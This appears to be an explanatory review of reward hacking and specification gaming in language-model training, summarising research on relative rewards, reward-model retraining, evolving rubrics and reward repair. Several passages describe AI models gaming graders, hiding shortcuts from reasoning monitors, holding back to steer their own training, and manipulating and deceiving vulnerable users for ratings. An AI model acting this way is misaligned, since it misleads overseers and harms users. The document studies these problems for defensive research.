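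The result held when Fu and colleagues trained for twice as long. The win rate of the minimum–maximum method fell, while PAR's stayed high. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers from a different dataset. One preferred the PAR-trained model's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from an AI judge. They were judging their own method, which weakens the evidence, but these figures give some assurance that the AI judge was not badly wrong.

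### Why the benefit shrinks under GRPO

Fu and colleagues also tried PAR with other models and training methods, and it helped less under GRPO. When Llama3.1-8B trained on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while its reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate fell to about 0.62. Qwen3-4B-Base had a slightly lower win rate with PAR (about 0.81) than with raw scores (about 0.84), and neither version showed sustained gaming.

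Fu and colleagues suspected that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which can cancel out PAR's compression of the scores. If a group has two answers that score 5 and 6 points above the reference, PAR gives them rewards of 0.993 and 0.998. GRPO then divides by that tiny spread and gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as it would have given them using the raw scores.

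The bound still has some effect when a group contains both exploits and ordinary answers. Suppose four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 8 points above the reference, and the one scoring 8 is an exploit.

| Gap over the reference | Advantage from raw scores | Advantage with PAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.88 | −1.49 |
| 1 | −0.56 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.55 |
| 8 (exploit) | 1.69 | 1.19 |

With raw scores, training encourages only the exploit, whereas PAR also gives the best ordinary answer a positive advantage. But once every answer in the group is an exploit, GRPO magnifies any small differences that remain between their scores. This could explain why PAR slowed the decline in Llama without stopping it.

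GRPO may still be safer than PPO in some settings. When trained on raw scores, Gemma2-9B collapsed under PPO until it won no comparisons, while under GRPO it showed only mild gaming late in training. Fu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and length of training for each combination of model and method, so the difference may not be due to the method alone. The comparison also doesn't test relative against absolute scoring, because PPO subtracts a baseline too.

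Llama did better with direct preference optimisation, which reached a win rate of about 0.74. This method trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is already marked as better. It doesn't score new answers from the model during training, so the model has no chance to find one that a reward model overrates.

### Win rates inside a group

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes gaming in image generation to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. The researchers used GRPO to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev, with groups of eight images per prompt. Its images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under another, even though the scores kept rising.

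Reward models often give similar images almost the same score. If one image scores 3.11 and the other seven score 3.10, the first gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a successful exploit would get if the other seven attempts failed. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. If a reward model scores darker images slightly higher for no meaningful reason, training can push the image model strongly towards producing them.

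The Pref-GRPO method has a judge compare every pair of images in a group of eight. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other seven that it beats. GRPO then subtracts the group's average win rate and divides by the spread, as usual.

Win rates limit how far one image can stand out. If the judge ranks all eight in a clear order, the best gets an advantage of 1.53 instead of up to 2.65. But win rates don't distinguish large differences from trivial ones, so the best image gets 1.53 whether the eight are nearly identical or very different.

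As a control, Wang and colleagues used the reward model's original scores to decide which image won each pair, then trained on the resulting win rates. This changed the form of the reward but kept the same reward model.

| Training reward | UniGenBench score | GenEval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
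| Win rates from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

UniGenBench and GenEval both test how well images match their prompts. On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO beat training on scores by 5.84 points. Converting the same scores into win rates accounts for 0.70 points of that gain, and changing the judge accounts for the other 5.14. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 points of a 3.25-point gain. Most of the measured gain came from using a better judge rather than from comparing images with one another.

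Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that relative comparison was the key stabilising factor, because the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The benchmarks could easily miss this effect, since an image can match its prompt and still be too dark. But the evidence is mainly a set of example images, and a count of dark images over many prompts would be more convincing.

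### A biased judge is biased in pairs too

To see which errors a comparison removes, suppose a judge's score is *q* + *k* + *v*. Here *q* is the answer's quality, *k* is a bias that affects every answer to the prompt equally, and *v* is a bonus for something irrelevant, such as length or flattery. The gap between answers A and B is:

(*q*_A − *q*_B) + (*v*_A − *v*_B)

Comparing two answers cancels the shared bias *k*, just as comparing a company's branches cancels the effect of a recession, but the difference in *v* remains. If two answers are equally good but one includes flattery that adds a point to the judge's score, the flattering answer wins 73% of the time. If both flatter equally, each wins half the time, and removing the flattery from either one would make it lose more often.

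When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random reversals do little harm because they turn a win rate of *w* into 0.1 + 0.8*w* on average. This moves all the win rates closer to one half but keeps them in the same order, and GRPO's division largely restores their spread. But a judge that favours dark images makes the same mistake repeatedly, so more comparisons don't average it out.

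In Fu and colleagues' experiment, scoring that favoured long answers led a model trained on raw scores to more than double the length of its answers, while its win rate collapsed. Asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, one such model described beaches, snorkelling and hotels at length but gave no prices. PAR kept answers much shorter, but they were still 34% longer than the original model's. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since PAR's answers won most comparisons even after adjusting for length.

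Comparing a model's answers with a fixed reference, rather than with its other current answers, can limit how far a biased judge pushes the model. Suppose every extra 100 words adds a point to the judge's score. Adding 100 words to an answer then raises its chance of beating an equally long one from 50% to 73%, whether the answers began at 200 words or 2,000. Because the model's current answers get longer as it learns, the incentive to add words never fades. Against a fixed reference that is already 500 words shorter, the same addition raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The incentive therefore weakens as the answers get longer, provided that the training method doesn't rescale the small differences that remain.

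Developers can remove some biases by changing how they present a pair of answers. AI judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so Fu and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and combined the verdicts. This works because the order has nothing to do with the answers. Swapping the order doesn't remove a bias towards longer or more flattering answers, because length and flattery are part of the answers themselves.

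## Does updating the reward during training reduce specification gaming?

Scoring answers against one another leaves a flawed measure flawed, but developers don't have to keep the measure they started with. They can stop partway through training, look at what the model has learned to do, and correct the reward before going on. A company that revises its budget every quarter changes only the standard. Developers who correct the reward change the measure, which is where exploits like the five stored answers get in. Their procedure is a loop:

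1. Train the policy on the current proxy reward.
2. Find answers that score well but are bad.
3. Correct the proxy reward so that such answers score lower.
4. Resume training, and repeat.

Something like updating the reward during training is now normal practice. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern training as many rounds in which a model writes new answers, a reward model or AI judge scores them, and developers use the scores to train the model.

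### A race between exploit and repair

Training keeps strengthening any exploit the model has found until developers correct the reward. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of answers and training doubles its odds every 10 steps. It will appear in 24% of answers after 50 steps and in 91% after 100, so correcting the reward at step 50 instead of step 100 would catch the exploit when it is little more than a quarter as common.

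Wu and Tang's experiment with penalties suggests that the updated reward also has to give the exploit a lower score than an honest failure. Otherwise, a model that cheats in 24% of its answers may continue to do so.

### Retraining the reward model on fresh answers

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the reward model's original comparisons, and the model's scores become less reliable. This can cause overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them.

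*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of training. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. In each round, a small language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a much smaller proxy reward model on those choices, then trained the policy on the proxy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

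In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that had moved just as far still had positive gold scores, as long as the researchers had restarted the policy from its original state in each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

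Each updated reward also went out of date. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores first became more alike as the policy's answers came to resemble the latest training examples, then diverged again as the policy moved beyond those examples. This happened fastest in the first round.

Keeping old comparisons was one of two choices that made a large difference. The best reward models learned from all the comparisons collected so far, not only the newest. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having more data, rather than from old data stopping old exploits from returning. By the fourth round, these reward models had four times as much data as those that used only the newest round. When the researchers kept the amount constant by sampling from every round, the result was only slightly better than using the newest round alone.

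Wolf and colleagues also had to choose which policy to start from in each round. They got the most reliable results by returning to the original policy and training it afresh on the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better, but it did not fix the worst runs.

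The most robust method was to restart training from scratch each time the reward was updated, rather than change the reward during a single training run. Companies can't do this with people, because a manager who has learned to game one bonus scheme brings that knowledge to the next.

The experimental setup also favored updating the reward, because the gold model both supplied the comparisons and defined true quality. The evaluator could therefore correct every mistake in the proxy. If human evaluators consistently prefer long or flattering answers, new comparisons will train the reward model to reproduce that preference more accurately.

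### Criteria that change with the answers

Retraining a reward model takes time, because someone has to collect the comparisons first. A rubric is quicker to change. It is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight, and an AI judge marks the answer on each one:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

A criterion with a negative weight penalises answers that meet it.

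People who write rubrics in advance mostly list what a good answer should contain and overlook the ways an answer could go wrong. If the question is how to detect carbon dioxide, a rubric might give 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also includes irrelevant chemistry would still get full marks. In earlier research, models trained on rubrics learned to describe their own advice as highly relevant, and judges often marked it as relevant for that reason.

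Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, added criteria to the rubric throughout training. For each prompt, they paired eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. Another AI model looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria, usually about eight after removing duplicates. They instructed this model to look for criteria that separate helpful answers from those that game the system. They then trained the policy with GRPO on both the human-written and new criteria.

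They also derived a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The difference between the update that training makes and the one it should make is at most:

*G* × (sum of the sizes of the missing weights)

*G* depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect its answers. If the missing criteria have weights of 3, 2 and −4, their absolute values sum to 9, and adding the criterion worth −4 to the reward reduces that sum to 5. This holds only if the judge marks the listed criteria correctly and the new criterion belongs in the true reward. If an AI model invents a bad criterion, adding it makes the reward worse.

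The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests. The rubric scores come from a separate set of prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval is a public test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Training reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
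| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from the original model's answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from pairs with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The updated rubrics did best on all three measures in the table, but led by only 0.3 points on the rubric score and 0.1 points on the length-adjusted win rate. Most of the improvement in the rubric score came from having more criteria, since criteria drawn from the original model's answers did nearly as well as criteria that were updated as the policy changed.

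Training with updated rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 25 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 2.2. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from longer answers. AI judges tend to favour these, an old problem that updating the rubrics may not have fixed. Win rates measure the quality of answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how often the model gamed its rubric.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Such a model can game a reward for accurate citations by copying passages from its sources word for word. At each training step, an AI model read a group of these reports, along with the material found during the searches, and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful discoveries, and others penalised faults such as copying. Without the new criteria, average performance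 on the tests was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training went on.

Rubrics also worked better when the AI model writing them searched the web first, because it needs the facts to write criteria that catch plausible mistakes. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, criteria written after a web search led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 without one.

To stop the list from growing forever, Shao and colleagues removed any added criterion on which all the answers in a group got the same mark. They ranked the rest by how widely the marks varied and kept only the top few. This makes sense for GRPO, because a uniform mark has no effect on the answers' relative scores. But it could let old faults return. Once the policy stops copying, every report gets the same mark on the criterion against copying, so that criterion is removed. If copying starts again, nothing penalises it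 until the AI model detects it and writes the criterion again.

The ranking also disfavors criteria that catch rare exploits. If one report in eight copies its sources, the marks for the criterion against copying have a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a criterion that splits the group evenly. When space is short, the ranking drops the criterion against copying. A safer rule would keep every criterion that has ever caught an exploit, but it would require more marking.

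### Looking for exploits on purpose

Developers can also try to find exploits before the policy does. In adversarial training of a reward model, they train a second model to write answers that the reward model scores highly but a more reliable judge scores poorly. They add these to the reward model's training data as the rejected answers in comparisons, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process. For example, if the reward model gives an extra point for every 100 words, the second model will soon produce padded answers, and retraining on the new comparisons will teach the reward model to score padded answers lower.

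The search finds only what the more reliable judge can recognise. Developers without such a judge can look for answers that several reward models score differently, since at least one of the scores must be wrong. But if all the reward models overrate long answers, they will give padded answers similarly high scores, and the search will miss them.

Wolf and colleagues tried a related defence, in which the policy's reward was the lowest score its answer received from any round's reward model. An exploit then works only if every reward model scores it highly. With the smallest reward models, this did not perform as well as training on all the comparisons, but with models about twice the size it came close by the fourth round.

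In effect, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, made the policy itself the adversary. They started from rewards that people had written by hand, in four simulated tasks where earlier research had found exploits:

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the policy learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join |
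| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts too much weight on the cost of treatment | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler square | Never waters all the tomatoes |

Most of each reward was sensible, so the researchers kept it and learned a correction:

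repaired reward = original reward + correction

In each round, the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward and compared its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitated human drivers. Because the trained policy had learned to maximise the current reward, these comparisons were likely to expose any exploit that reward still allowed. The researchers then adjusted the correction to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

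A comparison can be used to correct the reward in more than one way. Suppose the original reward gives 10 points for blocking the slip road and 7 for driving normally, but the evaluator prefers normal driving. The repair could subtract 4 points from blocking or add 4 to normal driving. Adding points is risky because the reference drivers may be mediocre, and the policy would learn to copy their mistakes. The researchers therefore favoured subtracting points from the worse behaviour, and left the reward unchanged where it already matched the evaluator's preference. Without these two rules, training was less stable and the repaired reward wrongly favoured poor actions by the reference policy.

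With both rules, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. After only two repairs, it was well ahead on three tasks. The final policies also outperformed the reference policies they had been compared with. With longer training, performance held steady under the repaired rewards for traffic and the pandemic but eventually got worse in the diabetes task. As in the experiment with the gold reward model, the evaluator was a simulation with access to the true reward. Each result averages only three runs.

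Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved a modest guarantee. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes, the comparisons cover everything the trained policy and the reference policy might do, and the repaired reward is consistent with all the comparisons. If the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it must be at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, if it were worse, the comparisons would have shown this, and a reward consistent with them would have led to a different policy. The guarantee doesn't establish how much better than the reference the trained policy could have been, and it fails if the evaluator can't see what the policy is doing wrong.

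### A penalty that adjusts itself

Developers who know what an exploit looks like still have to decide how heavily to penalise it. If the penalty is too small, the model still gains reward by cheating, but too large a penalty may discourage good answers that resemble the exploit. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the penalty rise and fall with the amount of gaming.

Their method repairs a model after its main training. First, they inferred a reward that would explain how training had changed the model's answers. They broke that reward down into many small features and looked for ones that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of gaming. In a model that had learned to write long answers, these included restatement, needless caveats and padding. They then retrained the model on the remaining features, with a penalty on the suspicious ones. After each update, the strength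 of the penalty, λ, changed according to this rule:

new λ = old λ + *a* × (measured gaming − permitted gaming)

Here *a* sets how fast the penalty λ adjusts, and λ can never fall below zero. If *a* is 0.1, measured gaming is 1.2 and the permitted level is 0.2, the penalty rises by 0.1. If gaming later falls to 0.1, the penalty drops by 0.01. Beigi and colleagues typically set the permitted level at 10% to 20% of the original amount.

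The table compares this with simpler corrections. The two columns come from separate tests.

| Correction | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Stop rewarding the suspicious features | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 0.45 | 8.8% |

Penalising the suspicious features worked better than ceasing to reward them. But the self-adjusting penalty did no better than the fixed one on these tests. Its advantage is that developers don't have to find the right penalty by trial and error.

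The rule also responds only to gaming it measures. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming to identify the suspicious features. If the model switches to an exploit unlike any of these examples, measured gaming falls and the rule weakens the penalty when it should strengthen it.

### When the evaluator can't see the exploit

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the best ways to notice a new exploit, because it often contains an explanation of the exploit. Penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can remove this evidence without stopping the behaviour.

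Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest failure earns nothing, and the penalty for being caught is 2 points. A monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning and 10% of those it doesn't. On average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, while one it doesn't mention earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Training therefore encourages the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

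More frequent updates would make this concealment worse, because each one would further train the model not to mention its shortcuts. To reduce the shortcuts themselves, developers need evidence that the model can't remove by changing how it describes its work, such as a record of which files it edited.

### Learning what the grader wants

Repairing a reward might also teach a model the more general habit of working out what its grader currently rewards and doing that, rather than giving up an exploit because it's bad work. The model would then respond well to every repair, as long as it believed the grader was still in charge.

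Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure this tendency. They took two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders reward one style of code while users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured:

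grader gap = how often the first copy uses a style − how often the second copy does

The formula refers to the style that graders reward in the first copy's documents. If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the grader gap is 50 percentage points, so the model tends to favor the grader over the user. The gap would be negative if the model favored the user. Both copies read about both styles, so merely drawing attention to a style can't explain the result.

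The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap stayed near zero. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version's choice depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded than the early version's did.

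As a check, the researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had deliberately trained to game its rewards. Its grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5.

The drift is not inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which part of o3's training was responsible.

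*Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a developer spends 1,000 training steps on one task, a habit that suits that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the steps are split evenly across 100 tasks, a habit that suits only one of them can be reinforced just 10 times, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 1,000 times. In the mathematical model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first. Training is already highly varied in practice, since Lambert estimates that it uses about a million environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test whether variety has this effect in real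 models.

Updating the reward could have a similar effect, because a habit that was rewarded before the update may not be rewarded after it, whereas doing whatever the grader favours is rewarded both times. This is an extrapolation, since the o3 experiment did not compare a fixed reward with a changing one. Repairing an exploit also removes one way for a model to satisfy the grader without doing good work. Still, the possible effect gives developers a reason not to judge a repair only by whether the model's scores improve. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes its grader rewards.

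### The closest thing to a rolling forecast

Even when developers update a reward every week, the policy still receives that reward at every step. A rolling forecast is also revised regularly, but nobody is rewarded for hitting it.

The closest counterpart in AI is a measurement that developers keep out of training. The gold scores in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues partly served this purpose. The gold model's choices shaped the proxy, but the policy never trained directly on gold scores, so the researchers could see when the proxy rose without real improvement. Rezaei and colleagues tested their models on separate prompts with human-written rubrics and never added the new criteria to those rubrics. If they had reported only the score on the changing rubric, nobody could have told whether a rise came from better answers or easier criteria. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward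 during training did not always bring higher scores on outside tests.

A measurement can gradually lose this independence. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training and releases the one that scores highest on a separate test. If all 20 are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the released version will appear about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. If the developer also uses the test to find exploits and writes them into the reward, the model is training on the test, and the developer needs a new one. A company does much the same when it starts paying managers to meet their forecasts.

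Keeping a test out of training is also not enough if the model can tell it is being tested. A model that tries to please graders may behave well on the test even though its score will never affect its training. Developers can reduce this risk by checking results that arrive long after the work is done. A bank can learn which branches made bad loans by waiting to see who defaults, and a software company can count how many of a model's programs still work six months later.

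## Can a learner influence the standard it is judged by?

Managers argue for easier targets, or hold back this year to keep next year's target low, because they care about later bonuses. A learning system will acquire similar habits only if its actions affect the standard it faces later and either its training or its own reasoning gives weight to that effect.

The ratchet formula extends to cover both conditions. Suppose one more unit of performance now raises the next round's standard by *h* units, and training gives the next round's reward a weight of *w* compared with this round's. If each unit above the standard earns *b*, the extra unit is worth:

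*b*(1 − *wh*)

For a manager whose result becomes next year's target, *h* is 1 and *w* is the value to her today of a dollar next year. These values give the original ratchet formula. Talking the next standard down by one unit would earn her *wb*. If *w* is zero, neither holding back performance nor talking down the standard earns anything, however closely the standard follows performance.

### A rising standard that nothing resists

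In ordinary training, a language model goes through separate episodes, each of which starts with a prompt and ends with a score. Under GRPO, the group average rises as the model improves, so giving good answers now makes the comparison tougher later. But each update depends only on the rewards in the current batch, so *w* is zero.

Suppose a learner makes a full effort on four of a group's eight answers, which score 1, and holds back on the other four, which score 0.5. Training discourages the four weaker answers and does not reward them for keeping the next average lower.

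*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simple learner that chooses repeatedly among a few actions with fixed rewards. The learner's baseline is the average reward it currently expects, which the paper calls a moving bar. The learner eventually settles on the best action with or without the bar, but with it, every trial after some point makes the best action more likely, even a trial of a worse one. The standard only rises, and the learner never does better by holding back.

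Self-play makes the standard follow performance even more closely. One model writes tasks and another, the solver, tries to solve them. A common strategy, according to *CompassPlay* (2026), is to favour tasks near the solver's current ability, so a solver that improves gets harder tasks. A solver that planned ahead might fail on purpose to keep the tasks easy. But if training scores each task separately, the solver loses reward for a deliberate failure and gets no credit for the easier tasks that follow.

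The model that writes the tasks is a different matter, because its reward arrives at once. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) gives a typical formula, where ν is the solver's success rate on a task:

reward = 1 − 2 × |ν − 0.5|

The task-writer receives a reward of 1 for a task the solver gets right half the time, and 0.4 for one it gets right 80% of the time. Training on this formula alone often produces ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only look difficult. For example, if a question had two equally good answers and one was marked correct at random, the solver would be right about half the time and the task-writer would receive the maximum reward. *Skill Self-Play* therefore rewards the task-writer only for tasks that pass a separate quality check.

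### When the standard moves before the score arrives

The weight on later rounds doesn't matter if an action can change the standard before that action is scored. Some developers train models on questions without having the correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model answers each question several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. Each answer therefore helps set the standard used to score it.

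*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes how training can go wrong when a model is rewarded for giving answers that agree with each other. By step 846 of training on science questions, the small model Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every question. In one case it answered 0 even though its reasoning had correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose. Because its answers all agreed, they all earned the full reward.

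The model did not need to plan any of this. If five of eight answers to a question are 0, those five each earn a point and the other three earn nothing, even if they are right. Training then makes 0 a more common answer to that question and, because all questions share the same parameters, probably to others too. Once every answer is 0, they all earn the same score, so the scores do not push the model toward any other answer.

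Self-training doesn't always collapse like this. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes runs that improve at first and fail later, when the policy learns to exploit its own labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) found that training on majority votes often provides most of the benefit of training on correct answers. At practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from other questions, so wrong labels mostly cancel out unless they push the model in a common direction. In the five models Wilson measured, wrong labels were no more aligned than random rewards would have been. Answering 0 to everything does push the model in a common direction, which may be why that error can take over. Even without a collapse, models trained on correct answers finished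 ahead of those trained on majority votes.

The nearest counterpart to a manager who talks her target down is a model that manipulates the person rating it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Because the persuasion and the rating occurred in the same episode, ordinary training gave the model full credit for changing its judge's mind.

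### Long episodes

An agent may work through many tasks in one episode and learn from the total reward. Training then credits each action with the rewards that follow it, and *w* can be close to 1. If the designer also judges the agent's result on each task against its result on the previous one, both conditions for a ratchet hold.

Suppose an agent can score 80 on each of four tasks. The standard for the first task is 50, and each score then becomes the standard for the next task. The table compares three ways of working.

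| Scores on the four tasks | Total reward | Total reward if no task can earn less than zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 0, 0, 0, 80 | 30 | 80 |
| 80, 20, 80, 80 | 30 | 90 |

Without a floor, every score except the last cancels out, because it is added as a result and then subtracted as the next standard. The total is the last score minus the first standard, so the agent earns as much by working only on the last of the four tasks as by working on all of them. With a floor, the agent loses nothing at the time by failing deliberately, and its next success looks like a large improvement. Jensen noticed the same thing in companies. If a bad year lowers the next year's standard, managers have a reason to make the bad year worse, provided their pay has a lower limit or the company excludes large write-offs from the year's results.

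Giving a whole episode a single score can reinforce failure even when failing brings no advantage. *Learning to Correct* (2026) studied models that got a second attempt at a problem if their first answer was wrong. When training scored the episode as a whole, success on the second attempt also made the wrong first answer more likely. Scoring each attempt separately made first attempts improve much faster, but it needed a further adjustment so that the models still learned to correct themselves. If a failed first attempt had also lowered the standard for the second, scoring the whole episode would have given the models an incentive to fail the first.

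### Selection among many learners

Keeping episodes short is not always enough. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for instance, can predict clicks more accurately either by learning what its users like or by making them easier to predict. It has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise its accuracy. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it, and revealed if it would.

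The researchers tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set *w* to zero, so that training counted only the current round and should have taught each learner to defect. Standard learning algorithms almost always learned to defect.

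The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to have been cooperating for some time scores 0 in the round that decides its ranking, while a steady defector scores −0.5. The method therefore copies the cooperator, although no learner's own training rewarded it for giving up points. Cooperation was more common when replacement was more frequent and when populations were larger, since larger populations were more likely to contain such a learner.

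Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed without any selection. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. Because it usually repeats its last move, it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. This raised its estimate of the reward for cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to swap the learners among copies of the game, so that the benefit of a cooperative move went to the next learner in that copy. A company could apply the same remedy to the ratchet by transferring managers every year, since each would leave her higher target to a successor. Swapping brought cooperation down to nearly its normal level in most versions of the game, though cooperation still reached 20% in one.

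It did not work in a simulated news service. The simulation was designed so that showing users an article always increased their interest in its subject, and the researchers measured how much the choice of algorithm added to this drift. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system can pass a test for this problem that a stronger one would fail.

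AI companies also select among learners when they train several versions of a model and build on the one that users rate highest. If each version keeps the same users for long enough to shape their expectations, selection could favour versions that lower them, even if every training run used short episodes.

### Models that reason about their training

A model that can work out how its training operates may give weight to the later effects of its behavior on its own. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier research which found that o3 reasoned about its graders more and more during a reinforcement learning run. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back to influence the outcome of their training when they have enough information about it.

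### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that is still learning its goal can influence the level of the standard it is judged by, and may also be able to choose what that standard measures. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function, the rule that scores their behaviour, while trying to maximise it.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Success as a banker is easy and worth 10 points, while success as a doctor is hard and worth 1. An agent in the child's place maximises the reward it will eventually have, so it asks the mother. It would still ask her if it had to lose 1 point to do so, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet the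 penalty makes it worse off on both scales, with 9 instead of 10 on the banker's and 0 instead of 1 on the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes its expected reward function, averaged over the answers it might get. For example, a child might learn whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking a parent. If asking the mother always leads to the banker's reward and asking the father always leads to the doctor's, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

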